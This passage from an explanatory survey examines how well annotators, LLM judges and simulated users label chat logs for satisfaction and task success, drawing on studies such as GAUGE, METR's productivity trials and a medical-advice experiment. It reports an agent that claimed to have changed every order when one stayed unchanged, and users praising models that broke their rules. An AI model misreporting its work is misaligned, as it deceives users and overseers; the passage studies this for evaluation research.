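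The study had only eight users, and the researchers supplied their goals, so the users had few private purposes for an annotator to miss. Ratings of the interaction so far can also reach a correlation higher than 0.36. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* reports a laboratory study by Schmitt and Ultes in which the median of several experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with user satisfaction. Bodigutla and colleagues point out that this method was developed using conversations about a single subject, whereas their own conversations covered several.

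Large differences between conversations are also easier to judge than small ones. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), experts compared 403 pairs of conversations and disagreed with the users' ratings on about a third. When the two ratings were one point apart, the experts disagreed with the users about which conversation was better 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When one user had given a 1 and the other a 5, disagreement fell to 16%. Some of the disagreement over small gaps probably comes from users grading by different standards.

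### Guessing motives and feelings

In *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders can tell why someone wrote a message or how they felt about it. A commercial chatbot showed users a multiple-choice question soon after they sent a message. For example, one user who asked about very warm indoor pools near Panama City had to choose relaxation, stress relief, comfort or curiosity as the reason. Three crowd workers, three language models and, for a smaller sample, three experts then tried to predict the user's answer from the conversation.

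With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Crowd workers matched the user's label 33% of the time, and the experts and language models about 42–43%. The models agreed with each other much more than the experts did, with a kappa of 0.36 against 0.12, but were no more accurate. Choosing annotators by agreement would therefore have favored the models without improving validity. When all three experts agreed, they matched the user 63% of the time, compared with 51% when three models agreed, but the experts were unanimous on only 46 questions.

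The task may understate what outsiders can do. Relaxation and stress relief are hard to tell apart, even for the person choosing. Annotators saw only the last five messages, with long replies cut to 300 characters, and the largest of the three models, with 70 billion parameters, was far weaker than the best available now. Several of the researchers belong to the company that runs the chatbot. Still, the users' answers did carry information. When Ma and colleagues asked a model to predict a user's answer to a new question, it did better with that user's own earlier answers than with outsiders' guesses at them, beating the best alternative by 1.5 to 5 percentage points.

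### LLM judges and researchers' own preferences

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with the users of a system that writes reports on scientific literature. The system reads papers a researcher has chosen, builds a profile of their interests, proposes ways to tailor the report, and writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers reviewed what it produced for them and were satisfied with 73% of it. Their complaints included profiles that applied a claim from one paper to all their work, proposals that would narrow the report too much, and reports too vague to be useful.

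Balepur and colleagues then asked four LLM judges to predict whether the user liked each output. The judges were given the same material the users had seen, along with a definition of each kind of problem and six worked examples. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one chosen for its similar style. Always predicting "liked" would therefore be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better.

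The test was deliberately hard, because the similar-looking outputs removed easy clues. The researchers acknowledge that another prompt or model might do better, or a reward model trained on more data, though changing the number of examples made little difference. The judges could read the same papers, but unlike the user, they didn't know which claims about the user's research were true or what the user wanted from the report. Such checks against users are rare. Among 31 papers on personalization at a major language-processing conference in 2025, Balepur and colleagues found only two that ran studies with real users.

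Li and colleagues replaced the users with simulated ones, which let them control what the user knew. They gave a language model a personal profile and a full task description, and it asked for help in that person's words, often leaving out some requirements. The agent saw only the conversation. The simulated user then rated the result from 1 to 5, and two human annotators rated 990 of the results without consulting the full task description.

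Each annotator gave the same rating as the simulated user about 37% of the time and came within one point nearly 80% of the time. They agreed more often with a separate LLM judge that also rated from outside the conversation, matching it exactly in 49% and 58% of cases. But the simulated user's ratings correlated more strongly with how much of an information task the agent had completed (0.59, against 0.33 for the judge's ratings).

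The LLM judge had also read the full task, so knowing the task can't fully explain the gap. But the judge's instructions were to rate the agent by what the user had said and who the user was, while the simulated user rated it against all of the user's goals. GPT-5.6-terra played both the user and the judge, and no real users gave ratings. The experiment therefore shows how such a gap can arise, but the gap may be larger or smaller for real people.

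### How far to trust the user's rating

If a label stands for satisfaction, the user's own rating is the natural standard, but that rating is itself an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Ma and colleagues note that the wording and timing of a question affect people's answers, and that the same person may answer differently when asked again. Even an annotator who understood a user perfectly would therefore not match every rating. Asking users to rate the same conversation twice would show how much agreement is possible. If users matched their own earlier ratings only 60% of the time, 35% agreement between annotators and users would look less bad.

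Many users also never give a rating. According to *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), users rated fewer than half of the Alexa Prize conversations it analyses, and those who left without rating may well have had a different experience from those who rated. The ratings users did give did not correlate with the length of the conversation or with the praise and complaints they voiced during it. An annotator who relied on those complaints would have predicted the ratings badly, even though complaints are sensible evidence to use.

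The user's rating is sometimes more doubtful than the annotators'. In one of the conversations that Chu and colleagues examined, the user suggested the same improvements as the annotators but gave a high grade. When the system failed to highlight any relevant material, some researchers whom Balepur and colleagues interviewed assumed that none existed.

Users can also be satisfied when their task has not been completed. In *GAUGE*, conversations that a human panel rated as satisfying were just as likely to have failed as the rest. An immediate rating comes too early to reflect the downstream outcome.

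## Checking labels against task results

Some tasks leave a result that a program or an expert can check. If a customer asks an airline's assistant to move a booking, the airline's database shows whether the booking was moved. For tasks like this, researchers can find out how often conversations that annotators or users rated as satisfactory ended in failure.

### The satisfied-but-failed rate

Researchers take the conversations that raters found satisfactory and work out the share in which the task failed, the *satisfied-but-failed rate*. They then compare it with the *base rate*, the share of failures in the whole pool:

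relative risk = satisfied-but-failed rate / base rate

If the relative risk is 1, a good rating carries no information about success. If it is 0.5, a well-rated conversation is half as likely to have failed as one picked at random.

The satisfied-but-failed rate can mislead without the failure rate for all tasks as a baseline. If 50% of the tasks rated satisfied failed, compared with 90% of all tasks, the ratings were useful. If both rates were 10%, the ratings were useless, because tasks rated satisfied failed as often as tasks overall.

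Relative risk also depends on which scores count as satisfactory. The *AUC* avoids this by using the whole rating scale. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings separate successes from failures no better than guessing.

### Satisfying conversations that failed

*GAUGE*, a paper by Amazon researchers, uses this test to examine a common way of choosing between versions of an agent. A language model plays a customer and talks to each version, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the company releases the version with the higher average. The researchers ran 25 agents, built on models from six companies, on 114 retail and 50 airline tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, and got about 3,700 usable conversations. Success depended mainly on a program's check of whether the shop's or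 airline's database ended in the right state.

Three people also rated a sample of 150 conversations without knowing which tasks had succeeded. They read only what the customer and the agent wrote to each other, and rated how satisfying the service felt from 1 to 7. Of the 150 tasks, 86 (57.3%) had failed. The panel rated 40 conversations 5 or higher, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, compared with 63 of the other 110 (57.3%). As a predictor of task success, the ratings had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The three raters agreed well with one another, so their labels were reliable for satisfaction, but they would not have been valid labels of task success.

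In one conversation, a customer wanted to know how many T-shirt options the shop had and to change every pending T-shirt order to a small purple one. The agent listed the options and said it had made both changes. The customer left satisfied, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5. But the agent had left one pending order unchanged, which the panel could not have known from the visible text.

The researchers asked the three panel members to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics of the service. The result therefore shows that satisfaction and task success can differ, but not how many failures the panel would have caught if asked to look for them. The panel also rated how helpful the agent seemed, which is closer to a check for failures but still an impression of the service. Of the conversations rated highly for helpfulness, 63% had failed.

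### What the judge could see

The researchers gave LLM judges two different prompts. Under one, the judge saw what the panel saw and rated how the conversation felt, as an ordinary shopper would. Under the other, the judge also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and gave most weight to whether the agent had followed company policy and resolved the task. These are the results for the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with the panel's for comparison:

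| Rater | Conversations | Satisfied-but-failed rate | Base rate | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | Panel's sample | 57.5% | 57.3% | 1.00 |
| Judge, visible text only | Panel's sample | 59.5% | 57.3% | 1.04 |
| Judge, with goal and tool calls | Panel's sample | 47.6% | 57.3% | 0.83 |
| Judge, visible text only | Full collection | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| Judge, with goal and tool calls | Full collection | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.50 |

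On the full collection, the judge with the goal and tool calls halved the failure rate and had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the judge with only the visible text. The panel's 57.5% and the better-informed judge's 20.0% can't be compared directly because they come from different conversations. On the panel's sample, the extra evidence reduced the failure rate only to 47.6%.

*GAUGE* concludes that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not on its capability. In the T-shirt case, for example, an agent can write that it has changed every order, but its tool calls show which orders it changed. However, the two prompts differed in the question as well as the evidence. A judge asked whether the agent resolved the task might do better than one asked how the conversation felt, even if both read the same text. Asking the same question with and without the tool calls would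 separate the two effects.

A judge that can see the evidence may still not use it well. In the T-shirt conversation, one of the agent's 13 tool calls was incorrect, but the judge that could see all 13 gave the agent 7 out of 7.

Many company logs include tool calls, so giving annotators those records can be fairly easy. The customer's goal is harder to supply, and the judge in this study had it only because the benchmark's designers wrote a goal for each simulated customer.

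### Why the ranking was mostly right

The judge given the goal and tool calls ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The ranking was accurate despite many mistakes about single conversations, because each agent's score was an average over roughly 150 conversations and the agents' success rates ranged widely, from 28% to 87%.

Ratings based on visible text were less dependable, even when models differed greatly in task success. A version of Qwen3-32B succeeded on 37% of its tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 78%, but their average ratings for how their conversations felt were 5.60 and 5.62. The judge that saw the goal and tool calls gave them 2.54 and 5.20.

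The judge's ranking was much less reliable for agents of similar quality. It ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of the 87 pairs (31%) whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, but in only 2 of the 211 pairs with larger differences. When the gap was under 5 points, it ranked the worse agent higher 45% of the time, little better than chance. A company deciding whether to release an update is usually comparing agents that are this close in quality.

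Some of those errors may come from the success rates rather than the judge, because the rates have standard errors of about 3 to 6 points, which can put two similar agents in the wrong order. The 31% has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 50%.

Averaging four judges didn't help. It produced the same 27 errors, because the judges tended to misjudge the same pairs. Letting the judge decline to choose between agents whose scores were too close worked better. It then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs, but its error rate on the pairs it did rank fell to about 15%. A judge from the same company as one of the agents can add a bias. Compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents over others by an extra 0.75 points out of 7, which could easily decide a close comparison.

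### Simulated customers and a selected sample

The panel's 57.3% is not an estimate of how often customer-service agents fail, because the panel read a *stratified sample*, meaning that researchers chose conversations from each of several groups instead of drawing them at random from the whole. The conversations also came from 12 versions of a single agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately crippled.

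One version was limited to six steps, so every conversation stopped before it finished the task. Its success rate was 0%, yet the panel gave it an average rating of 4.64, the second highest of the 12. Each reply looked helpful, and the conversation ended before the failure would have shown. Such failures are rare among working agents. In the full collection, only 3.5% of failed conversations had stopped early, so the failures the panel read may have been unusually misleading.

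The customers were also simulated. To check how much this mattered, the researchers reran part of the study with GPT-5.4 playing the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the judge that saw only the visible text, the satisfied-but-failed rate rose from 52.9% to 69.8%. But the new customers were harder to serve, and the overall failure rate also rose, from 68% to 79%. Conversations rated as satisfied therefore failed 0.78 times as often as conversations overall in the first run and 0.88 times as often in the second, so a good rating was weak evidence of success in both. The same was true of visible-text ratings on the full collection, although their AUC there was no better than chance. Together, these results suggest that satisfaction is a poor guide to success in tasks like these, but they don't establish that it carries no information.

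A real customer might behave differently from either simulation. Someone who had actually placed the T-shirt orders might ask for a list of the changes, or might not care about the one the agent missed. *GAUGE* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether its results hold for live customers.

The raters in these comparisons were all outsiders, but simulated users can also be wrong about their own tasks. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, simulated callers said they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, and 54.2% of those calls failed a check. Failure rates were also high overall, from 44% for calls with two requests to 76% for calls with four, so the callers' statements may still have been somewhat informative.

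Li and colleagues let simulated users inspect the website that an agent had been working on. For failed tasks, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39 out of 5 after the inspection. Part of the drop came from tasks where the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to, since the second rating was based on the original goal.

### Wrong answers in maths tutoring

*GAUGE* also reanalyses human ratings of maths tutoring conversations from the SimulatorArena collection. People had given 31 of these conversations at least 8 out of 10, but human graders had marked 12 of the 31 (38.7%) as incorrect. In one conversation rated 10 out of 10, the problem was to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then gave the total as 165 instead of 330 and congratulated the student.

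This test has no base rate, so the ratings may still have distinguished good tutoring from bad to some extent. The sample is also small. The case does show that a student who needs a tutor for a problem may be unable to check the tutor's answer, whereas the T-shirt customer could have checked the order.

### How fast programmers thought they were

People can also misjudge the benefit of AI in work they know very well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The programmers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

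The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before the study, they expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The programmers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they could not observe the benefit of AI, which is the difference between the two times. A log annotator does not see the time without AI either. Becker and colleagues could estimate the average difference because they had assigned the tasks at random.

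Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be one reason it felt faster.

The slowdown is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI was probably making programmers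 faster by early 2026.

The programmers' estimates of how much time they had saved differed from the measured result by 39 percentage points, and this finding matters more for ratings. It comes from one small study, and in May METR (2026) said it knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure.

That remark accompanied a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Both can be true, since AI may let a researcher quickly build an interactive chart that would not otherwise have been worth making. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier study.

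An outsider with the full log faces the same difficulty. In a trial by METR (2026), an LLM judge read 5,305 logs of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time actually spent gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. Its author believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. Even perfect time estimates would not show whether the person would have done each task at all without AI.

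Self-reported gains have since become larger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said in 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, so overestimation does not fully explain the gap between them. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into them.

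### Practice scores and exam scores

A correct answer can be a misleading measure of success if the user needed something else. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. While practising maths problems, some students used a chat interface like ChatGPT's, some used a tutor with prompts meant to protect learning, and the rest had no AI. They all then took an exam without help.

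Students who used the ordinary chat interface scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. Those who used the tutor scored 127% higher in practice, and the drop in exam scores largely disappeared.

An annotator who checked the practice answers would have marked many of the ordinary chat conversations as successes. That label would be right for a student who only wanted to finish the problems, but wrong for one who wanted to learn. No simple correction to the practice scores would fix the labels, because the students with the highest scores avoided most of the harm, while those with the next highest did worst on the exam. Bastani and colleagues needed both the exam and a comparison group to find this out. The exam was part of their experiment, but many downstream outcomes appear only weeks later.

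### Medical advice and what users did with it

Even when an assistant gives the right information, the user may not act on it. In Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems as if the symptoms were their own. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Doctors had agreed on the correct course of action and listed the relevant conditions.

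When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models did so between 66% and 73% of the time, depending on the model. Of the participants who had used a model, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition in their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

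Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out important details. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants' own choices were hardly more accurate. Models named a relevant condition in about twice as many conversations as participants eventually did, so an annotator who judged success by the models' suggestions would have overestimated how often participants identified a relevant condition.

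Choosing what to do matters more for a patient's health. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right course of action 57% of the time, better than real people did. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted which problems real participants would handle well, and not at all for naming conditions. This is a further reason to doubt that failure rates from simulated customers apply to real ones.

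The participants had no symptoms of their own, and someone in pain might describe a problem more fully or follow advice more carefully. The models are from 2024 and much weaker than current ones. Newer models may know more medicine and ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that would help users make better decisions.

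## Giving annotators the user's goal and context

A project can give annotators information beyond the log. The options, roughly from least to most effort, are the user's next message, records of the tools the assistant used, a goal the user wrote down before the conversation, a profile or memory of the user, and the user's answers to the annotator's questions.

The resignation example shows how each of these can affect a label. As before, 70% of users have decided to leave and gain 1 from an immediate letter, while 30% are undecided and lose 1. Suppose also that 80% of the decided users have savings and none of the undecided users do.

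| Added to the log | What it shows | Label for decided users | Label for undecided users | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Next message | Everyone writes "thanks, perfect" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Next message | Half of the undecided users ask how they will pay the rent | 0.65 | 0.65 or −1 | 0.49 |
| Tool records | The assistant used no tools | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
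| Written goal | Whether the user has decided | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Profile | Whether the user has savings | 1 or −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.38 |
| Answer to a question | Whether the user had decided | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Knowing whether the user has savings cuts the error by more than half, but it makes the label worse for users who had decided and have no savings. Their actual benefit is 1, and their label falls from 0.4 to −0.36. The written goal and the direct answer eliminate the error only because benefit in this example depends solely on whether the user had decided. For real users, it would also depend on what happened after they resigned, which none of the five additions can show.

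The average label is 0.4 in every row because these annotators already know the mix of users. Extra context would change the average if they had the mix wrong.

### The user's next message

Annotators who rate a single reply often see only the request and the reply. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) tested how ratings change when annotators also see the user's next message. Crowd workers rated 100 replies from conversations about films on a scale from 0 to 100, some with the next message and some without it. GPT-3.5 rated the same replies both ways.

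When workers could see the user's next message, their median usefulness rating fell from 70 to 56. Workers who couldn't see it had rated usefulness much as they rated relevance, but a film can fit a request and still be useless to someone who has already seen it. Seeing the message also raised the correlation between workers' usefulness ratings and two experts' ratings of user satisfaction from 0.55 to 0.66. For GPT-3.5, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.41, although a current model might make better use of the message.

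The message misled some workers, who called a film relevant because the user accepted it, even though it wasn't what the user had asked for. The correlation between relevance ratings and the experts' satisfaction ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for the workers and from 0.63 to 0.52 for GPT-3.5. Other workers ignored the user's reaction and went by online reviews, reasoning that a film many people liked must be useful.

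Siro and colleagues also report that the message helped workers agree when a request was vague or complicated, but the evidence is weak. For usefulness, 22 replies moved from the half with the most disagreement to the half with the least. About 25 would have moved by chance if disagreement in the two conditions were unrelated. Across all the replies, agreement fell for three of the four qualities. Since the experts were outsiders too, the study can't show whether the ratings moved closer to what the users thought.

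The last reply in a conversation has no next message to show annotators, and a user is most likely to have given up at that point.

### Training on feedback found in logs

If users' reactions help annotators, a company might skip the annotators and train on the reactions directly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions by labelling every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Little of it was praise, and users mostly rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, corrected it or asked for something missing.

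Praise was a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise were worse written than average, and many were attempts to get the model to break its rules, which users encouraged when it complied. Training toward praised replies would reward breaking the rules. Finding the feedback automatically was also hard. GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The researchers also had to assume that feedback was about the latest reply, though a user may be returning to an earlier one.

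They then tried training on complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. The researchers trained two small models on each set of rewrites, using two sources of logs, which made four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 fairly short questions, the models trained on rewrites that used complaints did better in three of the four. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they did worse in all four. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

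The judges may be part of the problem. In 19% of cases, a reward model that read only the original request preferred the rewrite that used the complaint. This rose to 48% when it also read the complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) followed this up in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting errors in good answers and asking models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%.

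The researchers next took the cases where only the rewrite with feedback had fixed the error. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better rewrite without seeing the feedback. It chose the corrected one 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's rewrites and 81% for Qwen3-8B's. On complaints from real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. Those two figures are less certain because a language model judged which rewrites had fixed the problem, and its judgments on real complaints agreed only weakly with a person's (kappa 0.24). Still, a log annotator who disregards a user's complaint may well prefer the answer that does not address it.

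Only about half of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered these out, which makes sense for training because most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. But an annotator labelling one of these conversations needs to know the user's personal preference, which the filter removes.

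### Tool records

Tool records show what the assistant did and what information it had. *GAUGE* found that they can reveal when the assistant reported a change it never made. They provide much less evidence of what the user wanted. If the assistant had emailed the resignation letter to the manager, the record would prove that the email was sent, but not that the user was ready to send it. An annotator who treats a completed action as a success could give a high label to the most harmful version of the conversation.

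### A goal written down beforehand

Without a stated goal, annotators can disagree about whether there was anything to achieve. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether WildChat conversations had completed the user's task and agreed on 62% of labels (kappa 0.25). They disagreed mostly about conversations with no concrete task, such as one where the user says "Hi" and the model asks how it can help.

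A project can avoid this by asking users to write down what they want before they send their first message. The project hides the note from the assistant and gives it to the annotator with the log, much as TREC gave its judges a narrative for each search topic. In a pilot study in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine annotators each played a user who had asked an ambiguous question. They read the context that the user had in mind but left out, then read the conversation and judged the final answer. The users in these conversations were simulated, so the context came from a dataset and nobody had to remember or explain it.

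The assistant cannot have influenced a goal that the user wrote before seeing any reply. But the note's usefulness depends on the question that prompts it. If both users in the resignation example were asked "What do you want from this conversation?", they might both write "a resignation letter", and the label would go back to 0.4. Asking what they had already decided would distinguish the two users. Users also can't write down needs they don't know they have, so someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not think to mention a kidney problem. Writing a goal may also lead people to phrase their request more clearly than usual, which would make the assistant look better than it is in ordinary use.

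### Goals that change during the conversation

Suppose the undecided user writes "help me leave my job" as their goal and, after talking it through with the assistant, chooses to stay until they have savings. The conversation did not meet the written goal, but it succeeded by what the user wanted at the end. An annotator who sees only the written goal may penalize the assistant for helping the user reconsider, which was the most useful thing it did.

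One approach is to have users check their goals during the conversation. In a study of *OnGoal* (2025), a tool for tracking goals in conversations with language models, participants wrote an article with a model's help and reviewed their goals after each message. They judged whether the latest reply met one of the goals, chosen at random, and whether the replies so far had met it consistently. This shows when a goal was dropped or neglected, but it interrupts the user at every turn.

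Updated goals also lose the main advantage of the first note, because the assistant may have influenced them. A user who came for a letter and leaves wanting a career plan may have discovered a real need, or the assistant may have talked them into it. Keeping the original goal alongside the later ones, and recording the message at which each change happened, at least lets the annotator read what the assistant wrote just before the change.

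### Context that researchers invent

Most existing logs don't record the user's goal, and their users can't be contacted. As an easier substitute, *Contextualized Evaluations* has language models invent the context. For a question such as "Is coffee good for you?", they write follow-up questions ("Do you have hypertension?"), each with a set of possible answers. GPT-4o then picks one answer to each follow-up so that together the answers describe a plausible user. The paper does this for 1,881 questions, with about nine follow-ups each.

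In the version closest to log annotation, two models answered the original question without context, and only the judges saw the invented user. The table shows the percentage of questions each model won; the rest were ties.

| Models compared | Judges | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 |
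| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 |

Adding context changed which model the LLM judges preferred in two of the three model pairs, and turned a near-tie into a preference in the third. People preferred the same model with and without context in all three pairs, though a modest shift would be hard to detect with only 100 questions per pair. The researchers suggest that LLM judges check each condition in the context separately and so turn small differences into a clear win, while people are more willing to call a tie. Context also raised agreement among the LLM judges by 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant.

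More agreement doesn't make these labels more valid, because the person with hypertension is invented and the real user may have had no health problems. Invented context is useful for testing whether a label depends on who is asking. If the verdict stays the same for every plausible user, the annotator can be fairly confident in it. If it changes, the annotator needs information from the actual user.

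### Profiles and memories

A real user's profile may have little to do with the question at hand. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models people's profiles and asked which of two responses each person had preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time for ratings of chatbot replies and 64% for answers to opinion surveys. They attribute the errors to what they call *persona sparsity*, meaning that a profile often has too little relevant information to predict a preference. For example, you can't infer much about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor.

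When GPT-4, the judge, rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100, its accuracy on the survey questions rose to 80%, but this happened in only 16% of cases. On a sample of 300, crowd workers given the same profiles were about as accurate overall as GPT-4 (63% against 62%), which suggests that the profiles were the main limitation.

The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* instead builds a memory from how the user rated earlier conversations. Its data cover planning meals, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill. To judge a user's travel conversations, for example, a language model reads that user's rated conversations about the other three subjects. It compares replies the user rated 3 out of 5 with those rated 4 to work out what makes a reply acceptable to this person. It then compares 4s with 5s to work out what makes one excellent. The memory records these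 two thresholds and the user's particular requirements, preferred format and usual spread of scores.

A judge scores each new reply using the memory. A final step adjusts for how generously the user rates by ranking the judge's scores and converting them to match the proportions of the user's past ratings. If half of those ratings were 5s, the top half of the new scores become 5s.

In a test on 6,474 replies to 90 users, a judge with information about the user agreed with the users' ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for the best judge without it. Copying the score the user gave to the most similar earlier reply reached 0.30, so much of the gain may come from knowing how a person tends to rate. In a smaller test with 20 users, kappa was 0.07 without a memory, 0.28 with one and 0.34 after the final adjustment. A stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, raised it to 0.42, which is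 still far from full agreement.

The participants provided the labels themselves, which makes this better evidence than a comparison with experts. But they were Chinese speakers, many of them students, working on tasks the researchers had set. They rated each reply soon after the conversation, before anyone had cooked the meal or taken the trip. The memory therefore helps a judge predict what will please a user. If someone gives 5s to replies that agree with them, the memory may record agreement as one of their requirements.

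When a model infers a profile from text, a guess can also end up looking like a fact. Balepur and colleagues found profiles that applied a claim from one paper to all of a researcher's work. In the resignation example, a model could turn a single question about budgeting into "has no savings", and a decided user with plenty of savings would get −0.36 instead of 1. Keeping the source and date of each entry would let an annotator see that this one rests on one message from two years ago.

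### Asking the user, or guessing

An annotator who can ask the user questions can learn almost anything about the goal and context that the user is aware of. But it is hard to know what to ask when a request looks complete, like the one for a resignation letter. The answers may also depend on when the annotator asks. Someone who has since resigned may say that they had already made up their mind, because admitting otherwise is uncomfortable, and a leading question makes this more likely.

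It would be much cheaper if a language model could work out the missing goals by itself. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested this on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing rovers. The simulated user in each puzzle had several goals, and the model was given only some of them. It was also given the steps the user expected, which most logs would not contain. On the rover puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the hidden goals and got the whole hidden set exactly right in 56% of cases. On the satellite puzzles, it found 55% of the hidden goals but got the whole set exactly right in only 15% of cases.

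No model asked a question until it was told to. Another language model, which had been given all the goals, then answered the questions. This raised the share of hidden sets that Gemma-4-26B got exactly right on the block puzzles from 18% to 55%. But Qwen did slightly worse on the rover puzzles, and across all five kinds of puzzle, the share of its answers that included goals the user didn't have rose from 11% to about 36%. The simulated user may have caused some of this, because it sometimes gave false answers and at other times simply listed the goals.

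Real conversations are very different from puzzles with a fixed list of goals, so these percentages don't carry over. But a model used to fill in the user's intentions before labelling could also invent goals, and the annotator would then mark the assistant down for failing to do something that nobody wanted.

### Privacy

The facts that most improve a label are often the ones users least want a stranger to read. Someone planning to resign may not mind an annotator reading their resignation letter, but may mind a great deal if the annotator sees their bank balance or their employer learns of the plan.

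Research projects can ask for consent first. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, participants agreed to the data collection, could withdraw, and were encouraged to leave out or change identifying details. The researchers replaced names with random identifiers and checked every conversation by hand. They also collected questionnaires on depression, anxiety, sleep, ADHD and autistic traits from 11 people. With so few participants, someone who knows one of them might recognize that person from the combination of answers, even without a name.

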